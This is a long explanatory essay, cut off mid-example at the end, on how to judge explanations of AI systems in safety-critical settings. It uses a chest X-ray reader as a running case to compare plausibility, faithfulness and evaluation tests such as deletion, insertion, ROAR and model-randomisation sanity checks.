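# How to judge explanations of AI systems in safety-critical use

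## What is an explanation of an AI system, and who relies on one when failure is costly?

An explanation of an AI system is information, meant for a person or a program, about why the system produced an output or how it works inside. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Examples include a heat map over an X-ray, a list of factors behind a refused loan, and a paragraph of reasoning above a chatbot's answer. People act on these explanations, and in some settings a wrong action injures someone. Yet researchers have not agreed on a test of whether an explanation is good. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) call the problem ill-defined, because what makes an explanation good depends on who receives it, their goal and the circumstances.

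### Why the code does not show the reasons

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program. If a lender's software refuses everyone below a certain income, an engineer can find the line of code responsible. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bloodstream infections, applied hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a diagnosis.

In machine learning, engineers write code that fixes the form of a calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters, until the outputs match a large set of examples. The code of a neural network that analyses X-rays consists mostly of instructions to multiply, add and pass the result on, and much the same code could sort photographs of cats. The two networks would differ in their parameters, which often number many millions. Usually no single parameter represents a rule that a radiologist would recognise, and an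 engineer can inspect them all and still not know what the network will output for the next X-ray. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, reports that the drafters faced the difficult question of whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand how the parts behave together.

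*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), gives a reason to want an explanation even when a model's outputs are accurate. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found a learned rule that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors had regarded asthmatics as high-risk and treated them aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to treat less would have withdrawn the care that lowered asthmatics' risk. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because the rule held in those records.

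### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses a formula from game theory. It calculates how much the output changes when a feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. In an invented example, a credit model gives an average applicant 50 points. One applicant's income alone moves the score to 60, her debts alone move it to 45, and the two together move it to 70. Income adds 10 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added after the debts, so its attribution is 17.5. The debts subtract 5 points if they are added first and add 10 if they are added after income, so their attribution is 2.5. The two attributions sum to 20, the gap between 50 and 70, but a reader couldn't tell from the 2.5 that the debts alone lowered her score. For an image,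 the features are pixels or patches, and the numbers usually appear as a heat map.

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a more complicated one, such as a three-question decision tree that reproduces most of a bank's approvals. LIME builds a surrogate for a single case. It varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues give the example "If your income were above $3,000, you would have got the loan", and point out that it also reveals the bank's threshold. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, so a lender could tell an applicant the one about income and withhold the fact that the model would also have approved her if she were a man.

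Some systems instead show similar examples, such as three earlier X-rays from the training data with the same finding. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) warn in *Interpretable to Whom?* that this can expose other people's records.

Researchers also look inside the model for features they can label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to split a model's internal activity into many features, which people then try to label. If a feature is active on sentences about poisons and on little else, a researcher may label it "poisons". Finally, a language model can give its own reasons in a chain of thought, which is text it writes before its answer. When asked for a child's dose of a drug, for example, it may write out the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication.

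In most of these cases, the explanation of the model comes from a separate procedure that has errors of its own. An explanation can therefore be plausible (it seems reasonable to people) without being faithful (it accurately reflects what the model computes).

Explanations also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) separates local interpretability, the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, the patterns a model has learned in general. The SHAP numbers for one applicant are a local explanation, and a decision tree that imitates the model for all applicants is a global one. The asthma rule would stand out in a global explanation, but with local ones, somebody would have to open an asthmatic patient's file and find the number odd.

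### The chest X-ray case

Hospitals can already buy software that reads chest X-rays and highlights suspicious regions, while a doctor accepts or overrules its finding. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* describes one such product, which has approval from the US Food and Drug Administration and looks for ten abnormalities. One is pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The software marks the suspected area, names the abnormality and adds a heat map with a likelihood between 1 and 100 per cent.

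The doctor's power to overrule the software matters because the two make different mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* compares one such program with two radiologists in their first year of practice. The radiologists missed more abnormalities but raised fewer false alarms. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, five or more radiologists contradicted the tool 86 times and were right 76 times. That count excludes disagreements shared by fewer than five radiologists, so it doesn't show how often a doctor who disagrees alone, as usually happens on a night shift, is right. Still, a doctor who always deferred to the software would have lost most of those corrections.

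A heat map of this sort shows where the abnormality probably is, but it may not show what moved the model's score. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and a network could learn to react to the tube. The map might then highlight the correct side of the chest and look sensible on X-rays of patients who have already been treated, but the network could miss a new pneumothorax because the patient has no tube yet.

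### Safety-critical and mission-critical

IEEE's reference page *Safety Critical* applies the term to systems whose failure could directly cause death, serious injury, significant property damage or major environmental harm. Its companion page, *Mission Critical*, covers systems that an activity needs in order to continue. A reconnaissance drone that loses its navigation over an empty sea may fail its mission without hurting anyone.

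The terms "safety-critical" and "mission-critical" are not used consistently. NASA counts mission failure among the harms that make a system safety-critical, and *Mission-Critical Systems Design Framework* (2018) notes that safety-critical systems have detailed standards, whereas the defence literature had not defined mission-critical ones. For judging explanations, it is enough to call a system safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, and mission-critical if its failure makes an operation fail. The X-ray reader is safety-critical, while software that identifies a target for a military strike is both.

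Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that the designers could not write down everything that matters. High stakes alone do not create this need. Aircraft collision avoidance systems, for example, compute their output without human intervention, and people trust them because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the systems in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot quantify a hazard they have not listed, and for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail. An explanation might reveal such a gap. By the same reasoning, an explanation adds little where testing covers the task.

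### Four users

Tomsett and colleagues propose asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable. They distinguish six roles, from the system's creators to the people whose data trained it. When failure could cause serious harm, four kinds of user matter most: operators who must make immediate decisions, developers who look for faults, assessors who decide whether to approve the system, and investigators who examine it after an accident.

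Operators have little time. In the X-ray case the operator is the doctor, who wants to know where to look and whether this particular alarm is false. The clinicians in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* found the heat map useful for locating a single abnormality. But the hospital programme had set the software to miss as little as possible, so it flagged too much, and the map apparently did not help enough in identifying false alarms. Some clinicians preferred to wait for the radiologist's report. In other settings, different people operate the system and make the decision. In the military scenario that Tomsett and colleagues sketch, analysts operate the system and a mission commander gives the order, so the commander may get only the analysts' summary of any explanation.

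A developer can spend days studying a model and wants to find patterns across thousands of chest X-rays, such as whether the score depends on chest drains or on the lettering that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner. Access to the model's parameters and internal activity is useful for this work, but rarely at the bedside.

The assessor works for a regulator, a certification body, or the hospital that is about to buy the software. The assessor has to judge how the system will behave on new patients, and one convincing heat map is of little use for that. The lowest level that Winfield and colleagues set for certifiers requires documents showing how the maker verified the system ("is this system right?") and validated it ("is this the right system?"). Higher levels can require the source code, the materials to repeat the tests, and details of the training data's contents and origin.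 To rely on the heat maps, an assessor would also need to know how often they match what the model uses, and on which kinds of film they fail.

Investigators need a record of what happened. The simple data recorders in early driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why, according to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the IEEE Standards Association's announcement of the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021. The levels that Winfield and colleagues list for robots start with a recording of the surroundings, followed by time-stamped logs of sensor inputs, commands and actions, then a log of high-level decisions, and then the reasons for those decisions. At the highest level, designers also provide tools for viewing the log.

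Tomsett and colleagues add that the system must either store each explanation with its decision or be able to produce an identical one later, which takes a lot of work if the model keeps learning. Even a frozen model may not reproduce an explanation, because approximate SHAP, as Martens and colleagues note, may pick out different features when run again with another random seed. An investigator of a missed pneumothorax therefore wants the film, the software version, the likelihood, the exact map the doctor saw, and a record of what the doctor did.

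*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need and treats roles as fixed. A professor of radiology and a first-year resident, for example, are both operators of the X-ray system. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) instead sort users by knowledge into AI novices, data experts and AI experts. That scheme leaves out medical expertise, since the professor may be a novice in AI and still know more about X-ray films than anyone who built the software. The patient may want to challenge the decision, and has legal claims that differ from the users' needs.

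### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways to test whether an explanation serves these people into three levels, and researchers still use their names for the levels.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher computes a formal stand-in for the explanation's quality, such as the number of branches in a decision tree or, for the X-ray system, the drop in the model's score after a program blanks out the highlighted region. These tests take little time and money, and anyone can repeat them. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly when earlier studies with people have validated the stand-in, but also accept them when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

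Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simplified task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in an input to get a different output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. For example, volunteers might look at X-rays and heat maps and guess whether the software reported a pneumothorax. A guess counts as correct if it matches the software's output, even when the software is wrong, because the test measures how well people understand the model, not the patient's condition.

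In application-grounded evaluation, real experts do their real task, or part of it. For a diagnostic system, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends having doctors make diagnoses with the system's help and having researchers compare the results with a reasonable baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, namely how much a human colleague's explanation helps.

*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* comes close to this level. Six intensive-care physicians first judged each film without the software, then saw the same film with the software's heat map and recorded a final diagnosis, which was checked against CT scans. However, the physicians had no clinical information about the patients, and their sets of films contained a higher proportion of pneumothorax cases than the study's full collection. A more important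 limit for judging explanations is that the heat map showed the software's finding and its location together, so any improvement cannot be attributed to the map as an explanation. Testing that would require another condition in which physicians learn the software's finding but see no map.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels to inform one another, so that a good score on a stand-in would predict good results in the clinic. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, and acknowledged that each cell would require an expensive study. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found evaluation heavily skewed towards tests without people, which are cheaper. By their account, however, one of the surveys, by Mohseni and colleagues, found that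 measures of joint human and AI performance dominate. That survey drew its papers from human-computer interaction and visualisation as well as machine learning, which may explain the difference.

Gipiškis and Kurasova ask researchers to state the level of every new metric, because a common error is to draw conclusions about people from purely technical scores. With the X-ray system, someone would make this error if they blanked out the highlighted region, saw the model's score drop sharply, and concluded that doctors who see the map will miss fewer collapsed lungs.

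## What could "good" mean for an explanation?

Six properties cover most of what researchers want from an explanation: plausibility, faithfulness, completeness, stability, simulatability and usefulness. An explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### Six properties

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to people. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate the explanation or by calculating how far it overlaps with one a person has given. Suppose a radiologist outlines 100 small squares of an X-ray as the sign of a pneumothorax, the heat map highlights 80, and 60 are in both. Together they cover 120 squares, so the overlap score is 60/120, or 0.5. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such scores compare explanations with human knowledge that is independent of the model. A program that traced the edge of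 the lung without running the model could therefore score well. The result also depends on whom researchers ask, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that several explanations may be valid for an ambiguous case.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. If a chest drain raised the network's score, a faithful heat map highlights the drain, even if that looks odd to a radiologist.

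In the narrow sense, a feature attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the change in the output. The SHAP attributions in the credit example are complete in this sense, even though they hide part of how the model treated the applicant's debts. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, use "complete" more broadly, for an explanation that covers enough of the model's behaviour, evidence or logic for its intended use. In their example, a heat map correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram, but it is incomplete for the radiologist's purpose if she had already found the lesion and the map shows nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or the next step.

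An explanation is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations. If the X-ray software gives the same score to a film and to a copy shifted by a few pixels, the two heat maps should nearly match. Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that an explanation is unlikely to be faithful unless it is stable. That depends on the model being steady too, because if a tiny change in the film makes the model rely on something else, a faithful explanation has to change as well.

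Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Pinto and Paquette regard accurate predictions as evidence of both faithfulness and understanding, since people would fail if the explanation were wrong or if they could not follow it. But they admit that people may predict correctly without understanding, and their own questionnaire illustrates this. It tests explanations of a neural network that detects students who are gaming an algebra tutoring program. Participants see a grid of 24 features, labelled v01 to v24, for five student actions, and decide whether it contains a pattern that the network has learned. Someone could answer every question by comparing coloured squares, without knowing what any of the features mean.

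An explanation is useful if it helps a particular person do a particular task better. For example, it might help a doctor recognise a false alarm or a developer discover that the model relies on chest drains.

In the X-ray case, an explanation can easily have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the network reacts to the chest drain, but the heat map highlights the dark rim of air beside the lung. A radiologist would find the map plausible because she looks there herself, but it is unfaithful. If the hospital instead printed out every parameter and every calculation, the printout would be faithful, but with ten million parameters, a doctor who read one per second, day and night, would need almost four months to read them all. A faulty program that highlighted the top of the right lung on every film, although the model ignores that area, would produce maps that are perfectly stable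 but always wrong.

### Why faithfulness needs its own test

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, since an explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, engineers can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a model. Its output will sound reasonable, but nothing guarantees that it matches what the model did. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because she has no reason to doubt it.

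Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, similarly distinguish explanations, which are the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which are good reasons for it. The two can coincide, but when the actual reason for a model's decision is bad, a justification would hide it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct doesn't help either, because those answers show what the model should have used. An explanation method also has to explain the model's mistakes, where the model may have used something else.

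Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that classifies text and highlights words to explain each output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs that come with meaningful words and so make better decisions, even though the highlights never show what the model used.

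A single heat map is therefore ambiguous, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sets out four possible cases. If the map highlights the rim of air, the model may have used the rim and the method showed it correctly, or the model may have used the drain and the method got it wrong. If the map highlights the drain, either the model or the method is at fault. The map looks the same in both cases of each pair, so a radiologist can't tell from its appearance whether to distrust the software or the explanation.

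Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or particular kinds of input, rather than demand perfect faithfulness. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where it goes wrong. For instance, heat maps might be faithful enough on films of untreated patients but unreliable on films that show a drain. A hospital could use that information, whereas a simple verdict of "unfaithful" would apply to every method on the market.

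People can misread a faithful explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) considers a system in which a selector picks words from a review and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. In an invented example, a film review describes an "interesting movie about the history of Iran" and complains that it is too short. The selector has learned to treat "Iran" as a negative sign, but it passes on only the word "disappointed". The predictor did receive only that word, but a reader will conclude that the complaint decided the classification, when the mention of Iran did.

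### Can plausibility do harm?

*The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) goes further and argues that researchers should stop using plausibility as a goal. A later version of the paper, *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), develops the argument and cites a systematic review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), to show how common the goal is. Of 181 papers in the review that proposed an explanation method and evaluated it with numbers, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most popular of twelve criteria.

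Suppose developers adjust an explanation method until its heat maps look more like a radiologist's outlines, without changing the model. The model would make as many mistakes as before, but more of them would come with a convincing map. Jin and colleagues describe a plausible explanation of a wrong output as misleading. People normally assume that a good explanation indicates a good decision, so they would accept more of the wrong outputs. If they later noticed the mistakes, they might stop trusting the system even when it is right.

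*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also offers a mathematical version. If plausibility has no connection with whether the AI is right, a person who accepts outputs because they are plausible cannot form a team with the AI that does better than both of them alone. In an invented example, the software is right on 90 per cent of films, a doctor alone is right on 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor accepts the software's finding when its map convinces her and otherwise relies on her own reading. If the maps convince her on three films out of four, equally often for right and wrong findings, the team is right on 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 80 = 87.5 per cent of films, which is worse than the software alone. If the maps instead convince her for 95 per cent of the right findings and only 40 per cent of the wrong ones, the team is right on 93.9 per cent.

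So the harm depends on how closely an explanation's plausibility tracks the correctness of the prediction, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites earlier work by the same group that found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions on two medical imaging tasks. But another of the group's studies tested 16 explanation methods on a model that grades brain tumours, and found a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision. Even at that level of correlation, a plausible explanation is only weak evidence that the model is right.

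The argument also assumes that plausible maps make doctors more likely to accept an output. To test this, the group went back to a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain scans with the help of software, and rated how well each heat map matched their own judgement. The group reports that the data support it. But a doctor who had already reached the same diagnosis as the software may have rated the map more highly for that reason, so the result does not establish that the maps made doctors more likely to accept the output.

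An obvious reply is that an explanation nobody understands is useless. Pinto and Paquette argue that people cannot understand an explanation unless it is plausible, and cannot use it unless they understand it. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility the most fundamental property and a necessary condition for every purpose. The neurosurgeons' behaviour gives this view some support. Jin and colleagues report that maps highlighting extra areas confused the surgeons, who therefore preferred maps that missed part of what they considered important.

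Jin and colleagues answer that explanations should use human "language" but not necessarily human "words". They mean that people must be able to follow an explanation's form but may reject its content. For example, a model labels a photograph as a bee, and the heat map highlights an area beside the insect. A viewer cannot tell what this means. If a line of text labels the area as a flower, the viewer understands that the model is relying on the flower and that this is a poor way to identify a bee. Similarly, if the words "chest drain" appeared next to a highlighted tube, a radiologist would understand what was wrong with the X-ray software.

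This answer mostly succeeds. Pinto and Paquette themselves write that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, and nobody could use that evidence without understanding the explanation. So people need explanations they can follow, but not necessarily ones they agree with. The reply still has some merit when people have no words for what the model uses. If the model relies on a faint texture that radiologists have no name for, a line of text won't help a doctor at the bedside, although a developer might still investigate the texture. Asking people whether they have understood isn't enough either. Sokol and Vogt (2024) warn in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that an explanation can make users falsely believe they understand a system.

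### The missing ground truth

A CT scan can settle whether a patient had a pneumothorax. To check a heat map in the same way, a researcher would need the model's real reasons in a form people can read, and anyone who had those could give them to the doctor instead of the heat map. The researcher has the model's parameters and can record every calculation, but the explanation method was supposed to make sense of these. A radiologist's outline of the disease can't replace the model's reasons, because it shows where the disease is, not what the model used.

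Researchers can partly work around this problem. They can build test models or data sets for which they know the right explanation in advance, and with any model they can change the input and see whether the output responds as the explanation implies. But neither method gives them a set of correct explanations for the software that a hospital has bought.

This gap causes the most trouble for benchmarks. A benchmark compares competitors by a standard everyone accepts, which in most of machine learning is the known right answer. Freiesleben and König see two honest ways to proceed without one: researchers can give up benchmarks and assess explanations qualitatively, or they can state what an explanation is for and measure how well it serves that purpose. If the purpose is to help doctors recognise false alarms, the CT scan becomes the ground truth again. Freiesleben and König complain that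 many researchers do neither. Instead, these researchers define a property, design a method to maximise it, and use the benchmark to promote their method by showing that methods designed for other purposes score worse.

Explanations cannot all be judged against one purpose, because purposes conflict. Freiesleben and König give the example of counterfactual explanations that involve age. Telling applicants that they would have got a loan if they had been younger doesn't help them get one next year, but it is what they need to know if they suspect discrimination. A benchmark that rewards practical advice would give that explanation a low score.

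Engineers can apply a stricter version of the same idea and judge an interpretation of a model by how much it helps someone do something useful. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in the X-ray network that is active on films with chest drains, and labels it "drain". The label is only a hypothesis. If switching the feature off stops the network from raising false alarms about patients with drains, and the network still detects new cases of pneumothorax, the label has helped to repair the software.

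If this were the only criterion, the system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong would count as good, because it helps its users. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when someone only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. But a warning light would serve that purpose as well as a heat map, without giving anyone false beliefs about the model's reasons. Faithfulness matters whenever people will act on the reasons an explanation gives. For example, a developer who acted on the highlighted punctuation would try to fix the wrong thing.

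### How researchers and practitioners check

Inconsistent vocabulary makes all this harder to sort out. Jacovi and Goldberg found that other researchers had called faithfulness, or something close to it, "fidelity", "trustworthiness", "accountability" and "descriptive accuracy". Some definitions of plausibility also refer to the model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. Under this definition, a developer who knows about the drain problem would find a map highlighting the drain plausible, but a radiologist who expects the model to look for air would not.

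To organize the tests that need no human subjects, Dembinsky and colleagues identified 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups under seven desirable properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They also compared their review with 30 others, many of which used different lists of properties. Two papers can therefore both report that a method is "consistent" even though they measured different things.

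Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. While 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, only 11 per cent formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. About 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 per cent included a user study. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which the analysis did not cover.

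The counts come from a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. The 11 per cent figures for papers with formal definitions and user studies are rough estimates, because an error rate of 12 per cent would be as large as the figures themselves. The general pattern of many methods and few definitions is more reliable because the gap is so wide.

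The same paper reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 76.5 per cent said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, although people who liked the methods may have been more willing to respond. Yet 15 people (44.1 per cent) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5 per cent had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Only four people had run a user study. The most common check, which 15 people had used, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. The X-ray software's heat map would pass that check if it highlighted the rim of air, even if the model had used only the chest drain.

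## Do faithfulness scores show that an explanation is correct?

Many researchers test a heat map by experimenting on the model rather than comparing the map with expert knowledge. They change the input or the parameters and check whether the output, or the map itself, responds as it should. Most of these tests produce a faithfulness or fidelity score. A bad score can show that an explanation method is useless, but a good score is much harder to interpret.

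### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed deletion and insertion, now the two most popular faithfulness tests. They wanted tests that did not depend on people's outlines of objects, because a model may rely on the background.

The deletion test starts with an image, the model's answer and a heat map that ranks the pixels. A program blanks out the highest-ranked pixels, runs the model on the altered image and records the probability the model gives to its original answer. It repeats this with the next-highest pixels until none are left, then plots the probability against the share of pixels removed and calculates the area under the curve. A small area counts as good because it means the probability fell sharply once the pixels ranked highest were removed.

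Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumothorax. A program removes 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the pixels in the order one heat map ranks them, and the probability falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed is 0.30. When the program follows a second heat map's ranking, the probability falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area is 0.55. The first map scores better because its area is smaller.

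Insertion reverses the deletion test. The program starts with a blurred copy of the image, restores the sharp pixels in order of importance and records how the probability rises. A large area under the probability curve counts as good. Deletion measures whether the model needs the highlighted pixels to make its prediction, and insertion measures whether they are enough.

Both tests assume that blanking out or blurring a pixel removes its information and does nothing else. Petsiuk and colleagues knew this was doubtful, and warned that the model may classify an oval patch restored on a plain canvas as a balloon. They chose blurring for insertion because it avoids sharp edges, but kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

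### Damaged inputs

A network trained on ordinary X-rays has never processed one with a blank square in the lung. Its confidence might fall because the square covers the sign of disease, or because the image no longer resembles anything in the training data. Its confidence could even rise, because air looks dark on an X-ray and a square filled with black might resemble a pneumothorax.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 feature-attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs, using different fills, including zeros, average values, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill, so a developer could look for the fill that ranks their own method highest.

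They also proved that the problem arises in a model as simple as a weighted sum. Suppose the output is 5a + b, and in one case a is 0.1 and b is 2. Setting a to zero changes the output by 0.5 and setting b to zero changes it by 2, so the highest-scoring explanation ranks b first. Adding 0.5 to a as noise instead changes the output by 2.5, and adding 0.5 to b changes it by 0.5, so the highest-scoring explanation of the same model now ranks a first. Methods that report only the model's sensitivity to each input score best when the test uses noise. When it uses zeros, the best scores go to methods that also take the input's value into account, such as integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input on the way from a blank input to the real one.

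Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations, but the steadiness came from a flaw in the test. About 80 per cent of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still very unlike the training data, whereas deletion accumulated 80 per cent of its score on images that were still fairly normal for the model. Picard and colleagues think insertion favours whichever method brings the image into the normal range in the fewest steps. None of the common fills they tested both removed the information and kept the image natural. They then designed a fill tailored to the model, which balanced these two aims better.

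*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats faithfulness scores for medical images as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, because a different fill, region size or order of removal can change the result. This seems the right weight to give them. Developers can also optimise for the score itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to rank pixels by optimising the deletion and insertion areas directly, and its evaluation alters the images in two different ways because the scores depend on that choice. A heat map produced this way will do well on the deletion and insertion tests, but it describes the model better only if those areas measure faithfulness.

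### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of damaging the image. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), removes the top-ranked pixels, say 30 per cent, from every image in a data set and trains a new network on the altered images. Because this network was trained on images with blank patches, the patches are normal inputs for it. If it is still much less accurate than the original network, the missing pixels must have carried useful information. Training involves chance, so the researchers train five networks for each explanation method and each percentage.

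The 2018 version of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* includes a check on artificial data. When the informative inputs were ranked last, the retrained models lost no accuracy until the program had removed 75 per cent of the inputs and reached the informative ones. On photographs, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods identified important pixels no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many heat maps of the same image, did better.

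But ROAR scores newly trained networks, while the user wants an explanation of the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result shows which features matter in the data set more than which ones a particular model uses. Suppose a hospital's X-ray network relies on the chest drain, and a heat map correctly highlights it. ROAR would erase the drains and train a new network, which could learn to look for the rim of air instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct heat map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues similarly acknowledge that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until ROAR has removed them all.

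*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network an additional clue. A heat map that traces a fish precisely would leave a fish-shaped hole, which the network could learn to recognise.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test called ROAD also have a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) fits this finding. Its authors suspected that two competing methods beat theirs in ROAR because those methods' maps were smoother. When they smoothed their own maps, the gap closed. Smoothing a map adds no information about the model, so at least part of the gap was unrelated to faithfulness.

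### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposes a test that changes the model while keeping the image the same. Researchers compute a heat map for the trained network, replace its parameters with random numbers, compute the map again and measure how similar the two maps are. They can randomise all the parameters at once, work through the network layer by layer, or randomise a single layer. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same, the map does not depend on what the trained network learned. Another version compares the trained network's map with the map from a network trained on shuffled labels.

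The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive influences on the output back to individual pixels, did well on other metrics but was found to produce maps that are independent of the model's parameters. A developer could not use these maps to find a fault in the model, because a broken network would produce much the same maps.

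*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test's assumption that trained and random networks should give visibly different maps for the chosen images. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, any map may have little else to highlight. The researchers therefore built images with more than one object and trained networks whose answer depended on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the right object and differed from the random network's. So a failure may be due as much to the test images as to the explanation method.

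Passing the test doesn't establish much either. The original paper illustrates the test with a model that is a weighted sum of two inputs, and the explanation is the two weights. Because these weights are the model's parameters, the explanation changes whenever the parameters do, so it passes automatically. It can still badly mislead someone who wants to know which input is informative.

### An input that says nothing about the answer

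Haufe, Wilming and colleagues show this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) with a problem they call Example A. Each case belongs to class +1 or class −1, with equal probability. The input X1 is the class plus random noise. X2 is only noise, but it tends to be high when the noise in X1 is high. In one version, the noise in X1 has a variance of 0.8, X2 has a variance of 0.5, and the correlation between the two noise terms is 0.8. Someone who saw only X2 could guess the class no better than chance.

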